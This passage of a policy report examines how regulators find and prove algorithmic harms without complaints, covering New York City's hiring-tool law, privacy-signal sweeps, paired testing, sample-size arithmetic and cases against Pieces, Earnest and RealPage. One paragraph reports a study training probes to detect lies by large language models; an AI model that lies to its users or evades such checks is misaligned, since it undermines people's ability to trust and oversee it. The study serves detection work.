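In June 2025 the commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Complaints would be rare if employers were obeying the law, but also if applicants could not tell that an employer was breaking it or could not get through to the department. The auditors noted that DCWP had never looked into why there were so few.

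The auditors also reviewed the 32 companies that DCWP had already checked. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has fully investigated these, and several may belong to one company. But even if half turned out to be harmless, the department would have missed most of the rest.

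The 32 companies also came from publications by Cornell researchers and the ACLU that listed employers with published audits. DCWP was therefore checking the employers that appeared to have done the most to comply. A company that used a hiring tool but had posted nothing would not have been on the list.

The department had some access to expertise. It had written an enforcement workbook for such reviews, and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised on the rules, was available to help. According to DLA Piper, the auditors found that the department had neither used the workbook nor consulted that office when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Finding some of the problems it missed, such as an auditor who was not independent, would not have required a technologist. The lack of engineers on staff therefore explains only part of the failure. The rest seems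 to come from the department's habit of waiting for complaints and the low priority it gave to a law it had not asked for.

Mayuga testified that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources, and that the law remained outside the agency's scope. DCWP had therefore chosen to educate employers first. In its reply to the Comptroller, it again cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are a plausible constraint, but the claim about evidence is weak because null compliance means that evidence of violations will rarely turn up unless someone with legal powers looks for it.

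DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to write clearer filing instructions, train staff, track complaints from start to finish, consult the city's technologists and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so few, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it said it might look at some of them. The reforms it accepted would help it handle the complaints it receives, but most of the people harmed in the example would still never complain.

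### Whether the department may look without a complaint

Published accounts disagree about whether DCWP can legally search for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues say that enforcement relies on complaints and that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation or discovery. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely uses it.

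The auditors' reading fits the other evidence better. DCWP's review of the 32 companies started from researchers' lists, not from complaints. When the department refused to search for violations more widely, it cited a shortage of resources, not a lack of legal power. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), although the firm discusses this power mainly in connection with consumer law. According to citymeetings.nyc's *How often does the agency initiate investigations without a complaint being filed?* (2024), the commissioner told a council hearing in April 2024 that the department did not track proactive investigations separately from those that began with a complaint. That answer suggests that the department conducts some proactive investigations under other laws.

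Wright and colleagues are right in a narrower sense. The hiring law does not let DCWP routinely inspect employers, as an insurance commissioner can inspect insurers, and it does not require employers to register their tools. DCWP could subpoena an employer it suspected, but without a list of employers that use hiring software, it has little basis for choosing one. It would need other leads, such as outside testing or federal discrimination cases, which the Comptroller's auditors used.

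Applicants probably cannot enforce Local Law 144 themselves either. The law firm Littler reads the law as giving them a private right to sue, but Wright and colleagues say it does not. Under the relevant clause, the law does not limit any right candidates already have to sue, or the authority of the Commission on Human Rights. That seems to preserve claims under other laws without letting candidates sue over a missing audit, so enforcement depends almost entirely on DCWP.

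### New leadership in 2026

After Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026, he appointed Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the FTC during the Biden administration, as DCWP commissioner. By November the city had given the department more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects more complex, data-driven investigations and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. It sells advice on such investigations, so it has reason to exaggerate the risk, but the department lacked this kind of analytical capacity when it reviewed the 32 companies.

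So far there is less evidence that the new capacity has been used to enforce the hiring law. The law firm Gibson Dunn's April account, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes action on hidden hotel fees, underpaid delivery workers and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees, but no case about a biased or unaudited hiring tool. In all of those matters, the victims could see what they had paid or lost. According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Compendium Holding Corporations Accountable for Worker Abuses* (2026), DCWP and the Commission on Human Rights still assign most of their staff to individual complaints and single worksites and spend little time on broader trends. Protect Borrowers is an advocacy group that wants the city to do more, but its description matches what the state's auditors found.

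In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside DCWP, which would run an online portal for complaints about AI in hiring, housing, credit and city services, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The portal would fix the misrouted calls but do little for applicants who don't know that an employer used an automated tool. Another bill, from November, would let DCWP challenge unconscionable business practices without first writing a rule about them, but the consumer law it would strengthen covers the sale, rental and lending of goods and services, not hiring.

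Two city laws from 2025 may be more useful against group-level harm. They require city agencies to track pay equity at employers with more than 200 workers, which would give officials data on groups without anyone having to complain. Officials could use pay data to see that women earn less than men at a company, but they would still need records of applicants who weren't hired to tell whether a hiring tool rejects women at a higher rate than men.

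Levine seems doubtful about the approach behind Local Law 144, which relies on disclosure. In *Remarks as Prepared*, a speech to a law school symposium in April, Levine (2026) rejected the idea that more disclosure can correct large imbalances of power between companies and individuals, and called instead for clear rules and vigorous enforcement. By October he was describing a city AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Local Law 144 is one of the city's existing laws, despite his doubts about disclosure.

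### When complaints are plentiful

One of Levine's examples in the April speech was the federal Do Not Call registry, where people list phone numbers that telemarketers may not call. Almost every step of the complaint process that fails with hiring software works for unwanted calls. People know when they get one and can report it to the FTC online, and they have filed millions of complaints. Yet in Levine's view the registry left consumers to protect themselves "without carrying meaningful consequences for firms that ignored them".

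He was arguing for stricter rules, and his criticism is too sweeping if it means that nobody enforces the registry, since the FTC has sued telemarketers. The calls have continued because a caller can hide its number, work from abroad, or close one company and open another. Officials know about the harm but have trouble finding the people responsible and making them pay. Complaints therefore cannot be the only measure of an enforcement system, and an office that repaired its hotline without adding investigators might only receive more complaints.

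DCWP's work on delivery apps shows that it can act on an automated system when it has a clear rule and regular data. The city sets a minimum pay rate for app-based delivery workers, and in January 2026 the department announced a settlement of about $5 million with three platforms over underpayment. Uber also agreed to offer reinstatement to workers whose accounts it had closed because its algorithm flagged them for canceling too many trips, which may benefit as many as 10,000 workers. Gibson Dunn reports that the department now requires monthly reports to catch violations early. Department staff can compare reported pay with the required rate without waiting for a complaint or examining the algorithm. Local Law 144 does not require employers to send the department reports on their audits or the tools they use.

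## Finding harms without complaints

An office can look for harms itself or learn of them from outsiders who test products or run into the damage in their own work. Some of these methods need little technical skill, and some uncover harms that no victim could have reported.

### Checking one duty on many websites

In a sweep, an office checks whether many companies obey the same rule and writes to those that seem not to. The best-documented sweeps concern Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that tells every website a person visits not to sell or share their data. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut and the California Privacy Protection Agency (now CalPrivacy) sent letters to businesses that appeared to ignore the signal. The four offices asked the businesses to comply immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney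 General Bonta Announces Joint Investigative Privacy Sweep* (2025).

The signal is one line of text, "Sec-GPC: 1", which the browser adds to its requests when the setting is on. When the setting is off, the browser leaves the line out, according to MDN's *Sec-GPC*, a reference page for web developers. If the line is missing, a site therefore cannot tell whether the visitor is happy to share data or has never heard of the setting. Under California law, a site that receives the signal must stop selling the visitor's data or sharing it for advertising, just as if the visitor had clicked a "Do Not Sell or Share" link. It must then wait at least 12 months before asking the visitor to opt back in.

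To test a site, an investigator opens a page with the setting off and uses a browser extension to log every outside company the page contacts. The investigator then clears the browser's stored data, turns the setting on and logs the page again. If both logs list the same advertising companies, the site has probably ignored the setting, and the two dated logs are the evidence.

California's AG used this method in a sweep of large retailers that led to a case against Sephora, a cosmetics chain. According to the complaint, quoted in JD Supra, the office used "commercially available browser extensions" to check whether traffic to advertising and analytics companies changed when the signal was on, and found that it did not. Sephora settled in 2022 for $1.2 million.

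A mismatch is a lead, but it may not be a violation. A site may keep sending data to service providers that work on its behalf, such as a company that records how visitors use a page. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United States, warns that existing lists of trackers mix such providers with advertisers, so its researchers built their own list of 2,083 advertiser domains. California's privacy law also covers only businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data, which an outsider often cannot check.

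Automated checks make mistakes too. For *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), researchers tested the websites of American banks with a crawler, a program that visits sites and records how they respond to the Global Privacy Control (GPC) opt-out signal. The crawler could not get into 234 of the sites, so the researchers opened those by hand. Six displayed a message saying they honored opt-out signals, although the testing extension had detected nothing.

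Some researchers check a site's own record of the visitor's choice instead of its traffic. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) tested whether a short code that sites use to record opt-outs changed between a visit with the opt-out signal off and a second visit with it on. This method is easier to automate, but a site may record an opt-out and still send data to advertisers, so the traffic log is better evidence for an enforcer.

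A lawyer or investigator could learn to check a few dozen sites this way, but checking thousands takes someone who can run and maintain a crawler. Neither method would catch a company that sends data to advertisers from its own servers, because that traffic never goes through the visitor's browser.

### What came of the sweeps

The three states did not name the companies they wrote to, so outsiders cannot tell how many complied or which later cases began with the letters. Colorado does not appear to have announced a case over the signal. California's earlier sweeps are easier to follow. A January 2024 sweep of streaming services led to a $530,000 settlement with Sling TV, which had made even logged-in customers fill out a web form with details the company already had (California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026)).

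The same sweep led to a $2.75 million settlement with Disney. When a logged-in customer sent the opt-out signal, Disney applied it only to the device in use, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If someone opted out on a laptop, Disney would still have sold their data when they watched on a television. A test in a single browser would have missed this, so an investigator would have had to use one account on two devices. Designing that test requires thinking about how people use the product, but no engineering.

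CalPrivacy's November 2026 order against Polaris, an off-road vehicle maker, rests on a similarly simple observation. Some of the company's trackers ignored the signal. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) reports that when an investigator clicked "Decline All" in the site's privacy panel, the click set off a Meta tracker that sent personal data. Some trackers also sent the browser to one advertising company whose code then passed data to others, so CalPrivacy counted at least five violations for each affected visit. It fined Polaris $910,986. The company neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

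For three years Polaris must review its trackers every quarter, and it must consult a technical specialist, who can be an employee or an outside consultant. The order leaves most of the technical work to the company, although someone at the agency still has to judge whether the company did it properly. The investigation also supported a case in Minnesota, which took part in it and received $150,000 under its own privacy law, in the state's first action since that law took effect in 2025 (Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026)).

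Sweeps find different problems than complaints do. Most new complaints under Connecticut's privacy law were about companies that failed to respond properly to deletion requests, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. People notice when a company doesn't answer them, but very few would notice a site ignoring an opt-out signal that their browser sends in the background. Connecticut's AG nevertheless made these signals a main focus of enforcement, according to Mondaq's *States Continue to Focus on the Right to Opt-Out*. Still, CalPrivacy's $1.35 million case against Tractor Supply, a retailer that failed to honor such signals, began with one customer's complaint.

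Many people rely on the signal. Amazon received about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), a request for review of the standard. More than 385,000 websites declare that they support the signal, and an enforcer can test whether they actually do.

It is unclear how much the sweeps have changed companies' behavior. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) cites a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. Some of those cases may not have been violations, because Google sometimes acts as a site's service provider and the law does not cover every site. But the figure suggests that a lot of tracking continued after the 2022 Sephora settlement and the 2025 letters.

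An even simpler sweep looks for unregistered data brokers, companies that sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. California requires brokers to register with the state, so CalPrivacy can look for companies that sell such data and check whether they are on the register. Of the 12 decisions that CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists from late September 2025 to late August 2026, nine involve the Delete Act, which contains this requirement. Such cases take little work to prove, which helps explain why there are so many, but enforcers learn little from them about what a broker's data does to people.

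Sweeps work when anyone can see whether a company is complying with the law. A sweep for missing bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 would prove little, because a missing audit does not show that the law required one.

### Shoppers and paired testers

Outsiders can also test what a system does. In 2025 Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, and Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, examined prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers in four cities put the same items from the same stores into their carts at the same time and recorded the prices. Prices for the same item differed by up to 23% between customers, with gaps of seven cents to $2.56, according to the California Attorney General. Each volunteer saw one ordinary-looking price per item, so none could have found these differences alone.

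The test needed organizers and simple arithmetic. It showed that prices varied but not why. Instacart said the variation came from random price experiments and did not depend on personal data. If so, some shoppers paid more than others, but no group necessarily paid more on average. To find out whether any group did, the organizers would have had to record their volunteers' race, income or neighborhood and recruit enough people to compare groups.

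Instacart stopped offering the technology to grocers. In January 2026 California's AG began a sweep of retailers, grocers and hotels, citing the Instacart test and earlier FTC research. The AG wrote to the companies to ask how they use personal data to set prices, what they tell customers and what pricing experiments they have run. The legal theory is that California's privacy law limits companies to uses of data that consumers would reasonably expect. The companies' answers could reveal whether prices depend on personal data, which the Instacart test could not.

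Civil rights groups have used a more controlled test for decades. In a paired test for housing discrimination, two people of different races but with similar incomes, jobs and housing needs ask the same landlord about the same apartment, and each writes down what the landlord said and offered. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester who had received false information about vacancies could sue, even though she never meant to rent. An office can therefore use evidence from people who were only pretending to be customers.

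One pair proves little, because an agent may have rented out an apartment between the two visits, but many pairs can reveal a pattern. In a 2012 study for the federal housing department, the Urban Institute ran more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Agents mentioned about 11% fewer available units to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters. The newspaper Newsday sent paired testers with hidden cameras to real estate agents on Long Island and reported in 2019 that the agents had treated Black testers worse than white ones in 49% of the tests. New York's AG later settled with some of the brokerages.

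Paired testing works better on some software than on people. A tester can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a single changed result shows that the name mattered. If the system has some randomness, as many chatbots do, the tester needs to repeat the test.

But matched résumés can miss disparate impact. If a hiring tool marks down applicants with employment gaps, and women have more such gaps, then two identical résumés, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, will get the same score, even though real women will fail more often. To detect this, enforcers need test applicants who differ in the ways that real men and women do, which requires data on real applicants.

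Testers also cannot reach every system. Anyone can question a chatbot or compare prices, and many résumé screeners accept an application from any visitor. But tenant and credit scores depend on real people's files, so testers cannot get scores for invented applicants.

### How many test applicants an office needs

Chance can produce a gap between two groups even when a tool treats them alike, and these chance gaps tend to be larger in smaller tests. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, exactly the four-fifths threshold. An office wants a test large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, the usual standard for statistical significance.

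The standard formula for the number of applicants per group, n, uses the two pass rates and their average, 45%. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² / (0.50 − 0.40)²

n = [1.379 + 0.588]² / 0.01 ≈ 387

The office therefore needs about 390 men and 390 women, or 780 applications in all. With groups of that size, an observed gap is significant if it is larger than about seven percentage points. Since the true gap is ten points, the test will find a significant gap about four times in five. With only 50 applicants per group, the observed gap would have to be almost 20 points to be significant, and the office would detect the bias only about 17% of the time. A small test that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair.

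The number needed rises quickly if the gap is smaller or the tool passes few people:

| Pass rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | about 390 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.9 | about 1,570 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | about 3,200 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | about 6,700 |

Highly selective tools are the hardest to test, even at the same impact ratio. An employer that interviews one applicant in twenty would probably notice the 13,400 invented résumés needed for a test.

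Matched pairs can reduce the number of applications needed because the two members of each pair have the same qualifications. Suppose that only the man passes in 15% of pairs and only the woman passes in 5%, so the net gap is again ten points. The office would then need about 155 pairs, or 310 applications. This reduction applies only to differences that matched pairs can reveal.

An office that sweeps many companies must also expect false alarms. If it tests 100 fair tools at the 5% level, about five will appear biased. A sensible office would retest those five before sending any CIDs. The calculation requires a spreadsheet and some training in statistics. It is usually harder to create hundreds of believable applicants and get them through the employer's system unnoticed.

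### What an office can learn from answers alone

A black-box test examines a system only by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Companies often resist deeper access, arguing that it would expose trade secrets or private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from deeper access. They varied how much of the model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had. To simulate the auditor, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three auditing tasks.

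In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor who sees enough of the model's outputs has nearly everything needed to calculate the gap.

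In the second task, the probe had to detect manipulated answers. The simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a similar input, chosen to reverse the result. With access only to the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. It did better with access to the raw score behind each answer, and better still with access to some of the model's internal layers.

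The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With the text and word probabilities of 3,000 replies, the probe scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Probes with all the data and access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but scored only 0.67 on new kinds. An office that bought a lie detector would therefore have to ask what kinds of lies it was trained on.

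The first two tasks involved only small models with five input variables, trained on artificial data. Real hiring or credit tools have many more inputs and may behave differently for different groups of applicants. The probe that estimated fairness gaps had also trained on more than 1,000 models whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no enforcement office has such a collection. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to real cases. The main results still seem likely to carry over because they follow from the nature of the tasks. Outputs contain the information needed to compare groups, but a yes or no alone doesn't show whether it came from the right input.

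An office can look for unequal outcomes by querying a product, without seeing its code, if it can make enough queries and the answers are genuine. An office that asks a company to run a demonstration, as New York City's consumer department plans to do with hiring tools, cannot safely assume the answers are genuine, because the company could show a different system from the one it uses on applicants.

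Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on the road and found much higher emissions, which led to the company's admission in 2015. An office can likewise test a product through the same channel as ordinary customers, without announcing itself. It can also use a CID to obtain records of past decisions and check whether the system gives the same answers to the same inputs, though a mismatch may have an innocent explanation if the company has updated its model. Neither step requires access to the model's internals.

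### Reporters, legal aid lawyers and whistleblowers

Some harms come to light because someone outside the government follows up on an odd case, as happened with GM and drivers' data. After his insurance premium rose by 21%, a Chevrolet driver near Seattle asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file and found a record of 640 trips. The New York Times published his story in March 2024, and states began to act that year. Reporting on RealPage also came before the states' rent-fixing cases. An office needs little technical skill to follow up such a story, but reporters choose subjects that interest readers, and a mediocre scoring tool may never become news.

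Whistleblowers can reveal what a company already knows. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. A coalition of AGs announced an investigation that November, and dozens of states sued the company, now called Meta, in 2023. To use a whistleblower, an office needs lawyers who can read internal documents and protect the source. Whistleblowing is one of the few routes that could reveal a group-level harm without any testing, because an employee may have seen the company's own comparison of groups. An employee can't disclose that comparison if the company never made it.

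Legal aid lawyers, who represent poor people for free, hear from many people harmed by the same program. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed disabled and elderly people on Medicaid and used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care each would receive. That year the state switched to an algorithm that used each person's answers to a long questionnaire to sort them into a category with a fixed number of hours. A nurse entered the answers but could not override the result.

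Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed and eating, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. Others called Legal Aid of Arkansas to say that their hours had dropped though their health had not improved, and that the nurses could say only that the computer had decided. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer there, took the cases to court, obtained the algorithm and learned how it worked.

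The litigation uncovered errors that no caller could have seen. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. De Liban was not an engineer, but the algorithm was a fixed set of conditions, so he could trace how a client's answers led to a category. A lawyer could not trace a decision through a large neural network that way.

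The state lost mainly on procedure. In 2018 a judge ordered the agency to stop using the system because the agency had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. The plaintiffs had to prove only that the state had adopted the algorithm unlawfully, not that it was a bad way to allocate care.

This route worked because people could compare their care before and after the change, and because they turned to the same small group of lawyers. Someone who joined the program after the switch and received too few hours would have had no earlier figure for comparison, and might never have called. Rejected job applicants usually lack a comparison too. An AG might also have been slow to act in Arkansas, since AGs normally defend state agencies in court. But an AG's consumer division could regularly ask legal aid offices what their clients are reporting, without needing a technologist. It might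 then hear of a faulty private system, such as a tenant screening score, while the individual complaints still looked unrelated.

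## Proving a violation without explaining the model

The Arkansas plaintiffs stopped a faulty algorithm by proving that the state had skipped a public notice. Their lawyer had worked out how the algorithm went wrong, but the ruling did not depend on that explanation. Enforcers can often avoid explaining the algorithm too, because few laws require them to show why a system produced a result. An office may need to prove only that a company made a false claim, disadvantaged a protected group, pooled data with rivals or lacked a license. These theories require different amounts of technical evidence, and for each one, documents and outcomes are sometimes not enough.

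### Deception: an advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, the Dallas company whose generative AI software summarizes hospital patients' records, advertised how rarely the software "hallucinates", which here would mean putting something in a summary that the record does not support. Pieces put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 per 100,000 (also 0.001%), according to Healthcare Dive. The company had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate held for 5.4 million summaries, fewer than 54 would contain a severe hallucination.

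Most of the elements of deception would have been easy for Texas to prove. The advertisements prove that the claim was made, and the claim is material because a hospital cares how often a summary is wrong. Only falsity requires measurement, and an office can do that without examining the software by having a nurse or doctor compare a sample of summaries with the patients' records and count the mistakes.

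If the true rate of severe errors were one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 summaries would contain about three. At the advertised rate, it would contain 0.03 on average, and the chance of finding three or more would be less than one in 200,000. One reader spending five minutes per summary could discredit the claim in about six weeks.

Confirming the claim would take far more work. If reviewers find no severe errors in n summaries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate of one in 100,000, they would need to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. A company that advertises such a rate should have evidence on that scale, so an investigator should start by demanding the tests behind the number. The FTC treats an objective claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it. State courts often follow FTC precedent,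 and where they do, a lack of tests may be enough to win the case.

A false statement in a summary counts against the advertised error rate whether it came from the training data, the instructions given to the model or a badly scanned record. The harder dispute would be over the definition of "severe", since a company can define it so narrowly that few errors qualify. A state would need a clinician to contest that definition.

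Texas never had to present such proof. Its AG alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and violated the state's deceptive practices act. In late August 2024, the two sides asked a district court to approve an assurance of voluntary compliance, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The AG announced it on September 18. Pieces paid nothing, according to the law firm Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. It agreed to disclose its accuracy metrics clearly in its marketing and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and misuses that could increase the risk of errors. In return, the state released its claims about the metrics.

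The agreement lasts five years, but the AG can rescind it after one year if the company asks. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline reported that the company also said the AG's press release misrepresented the agreement.

The same errors would have been much harder to challenge if Pieces had advertised no error rate and called its product a drafting aid that clinicians must check. A state can sue over a misleading omission, but it has to show what buyers expected and that the missing fact would have changed their decision. Hospitals can run their own trials before they buy, which weakens the state's case. Other vendors may decide to publish fewer numbers, which would leave hospitals knowing less about the tools they use.

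Massachusetts has tried to apply deception law to a company that made no specific promise. In its case against the student lender Earnest, the AG alleged that consumers "reasonably expected" the company to use its underwriting technology lawfully. If courts accepted that argument, nearly any unlawful use of an algorithm could also be deceptive. But the state would still have to prove that the use was unlawful, which in Earnest's case mainly meant proving discrimination.

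### Discrimination: a lender's variables and rules

Earnest used a model to decide whether to refinance an applicant's student loans and at what interest rate. The first version was a scorecard for which staff chose the variables and their weights, and a higher total meant better terms. One variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a college's borrowers default on their loans. An applicant from a college with a high rate could lose points despite having repaid every loan on time.

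According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms. Earnest stopped using it in September 2017. Until June 2023, the company also had a "knockout rule" that automatically declined applicants without at least a green card before assessing whether they could repay. The AG alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

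The AG made five groups of allegations, and only the one about the default rate depends on comparing racial groups' outcomes. The knockout rule was a written condition that an investigator could read. The others concern how the company worked:

- Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendation. They had no written policy for making exceptions, and their internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases.
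- When Earnest declined someone, employees chose the reason from a drop-down menu that at times left out education variables the model used. They sometimes picked another reason, so the applicant received a false explanation.
- Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. Its own policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received a certification.

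A lawyer can prove all of this from policies, chat logs and a list of menu options. The AG also treated the failure to test as an unfair practice in itself. That approach suits a generalist office, which only has to show that the company never ran the test and doesn't have to run it.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

If the default-rate claim had gone to trial, the burden of proof would have shifted between the two sides. In 1991, Congress wrote this process for employment cases into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. Courts use a similar process in housing and lending cases, though the details vary.

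The enforcer must first prove that a particular practice causes a significant disparity between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. When analysts rescore the same applications without the college default rate, the approval rates become 61% and 55%, a ratio of 0.90. That variable therefore accounts for most of the gap. This test requires a table of applications, a copy of the scoring formula and someone who can use a spreadsheet.

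The burden then shifts to the company, which must justify the practice as necessary to its business. The lender would have to show that the default rate helps predict who will repay. This step suits an office without engineers because the company has to explain its own model, and its defense will suffer if its staff cannot support the explanation.

If the company succeeds, the enforcer must show that another practice would meet the same need with less disparity. In the example, the enforcer would propose dropping the variable. The lender would have trouble defending the variable if dropping it raised defaults only from 4.0% to 4.1% of loans, but would probably win if defaults rose to 6%. An office usually needs a data scientist for this step, because someone has to build the alternative and estimate how it would have performed.

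The first step can also be harder than the example suggests, because federal rules generally bar lenders from asking student loan applicants about their race. Analysts instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, which is often wrong about individuals but gives usable averages for large groups. The settlement with Earnest contains neither approval rates nor the office's method for comparing racial groups, so outsiders cannot check the size of the disparity.

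Earnest's scorecard was also easy to examine because each variable had its own points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of variables, and if an analyst removes one, others can take its place. For example, an applicant's address and degree may partly predict a college's default rate. Title VII, which covers jobs but not loans, partly addresses this problem by letting a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. An office could then prove a disparity from outcomes alone, but it would still need an expert at the third step.

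The law on lending is less settled. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In late 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from the regulation it writes under the act. Massachusetts brought its claims under its own consumer protection law but drew much of their content from the federal act, so a similar case about more recent loans may need a firmer basis in state law.

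### What Earnest agreed to

Earnest denied breaking any law and paid the state $2.5 million. It agreed not to use the college default rate or a college's rank in its models, and to drop the green-card rule if it was still using it. It must test its models and knockout rules for compliance with fair lending law every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also use interpretable models, whose decisions people can follow, and check that the reasons it gives rejected applicants are accurate.

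The settlement's record-keeping duty may matter more to an enforcer than the payment. For each application, Earnest must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision, the price and whether the borrower later fell behind. An analyst could use those data for all three steps of a disparate impact claim. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office can ask for the raw data on state residents, and the company must report on its compliance each year for three years after an initial review. An office with four people on the case secured data that it would otherwise have needed a civil investigative demand to obtain. Someone still has to analyze the data, and the settlement does not set a level of disparity that counts as a failure.

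### Price coordination: RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that the software used private data from competing landlords. In one Seattle neighborhood, ten property managers oversaw 70% of the apartments, and all ten used RealPage's software. A tenant could not have discovered this, because she would see only her own rent and perhaps a few nearby listings. Renters sued within days of the article.

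The District of Columbia's attorney general sued in November 2023. The Justice Department and a group of states followed in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six property companies to the case, according to Multifamily Dive. Fortune (2025) lists ten states that had joined that suit. Other states, including Arizona and Kentucky, brought their own cases.

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In *State AGs Continue Actions Against "RealPage Landlords," Multistate Settles for $7 Million*, the law firm Kelley Drye describes the states' theory that landlords gave RealPage their data, discussed pricing strategy, and understood that the software would use the pooled data to recommend rents to all of them. An office can prove that with contracts, emails and training materials, and does not need to prove that landlords met to set rents. The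 federal complaint quotes a landlord who said he liked the product because it used other subscribers' proprietary data and added, "That's classic price fixing".

Proving the effect on rents is harder. Courts treat plain agreements between rivals to fix prices as illegal in themselves, so the plaintiff need not show that prices rose. For most other agreements, they apply the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must show harm to competition in a defined market. In December 2023 the federal judge in the renters' case let their main claims proceed but chose the rule of reason. Under that rule, a plaintiff needs an economist to estimate what rents would have been without the software. Landlords who buy it may own newer or larger buildings, and rents were rising almost everywhere in 2021 and 2022, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading.

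Documents also may not show what the software does with the data. In 2025, a California judge ruled for Yardi, a rival of RealPage, after an examination of Yardi's source code indicated that its program did not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend another's rents. In such a case, the emails and marketing slides a lawyer gathers may conflict with the code, and an office without an expert could not tell before filing suit.

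### Federal experts and state persistence

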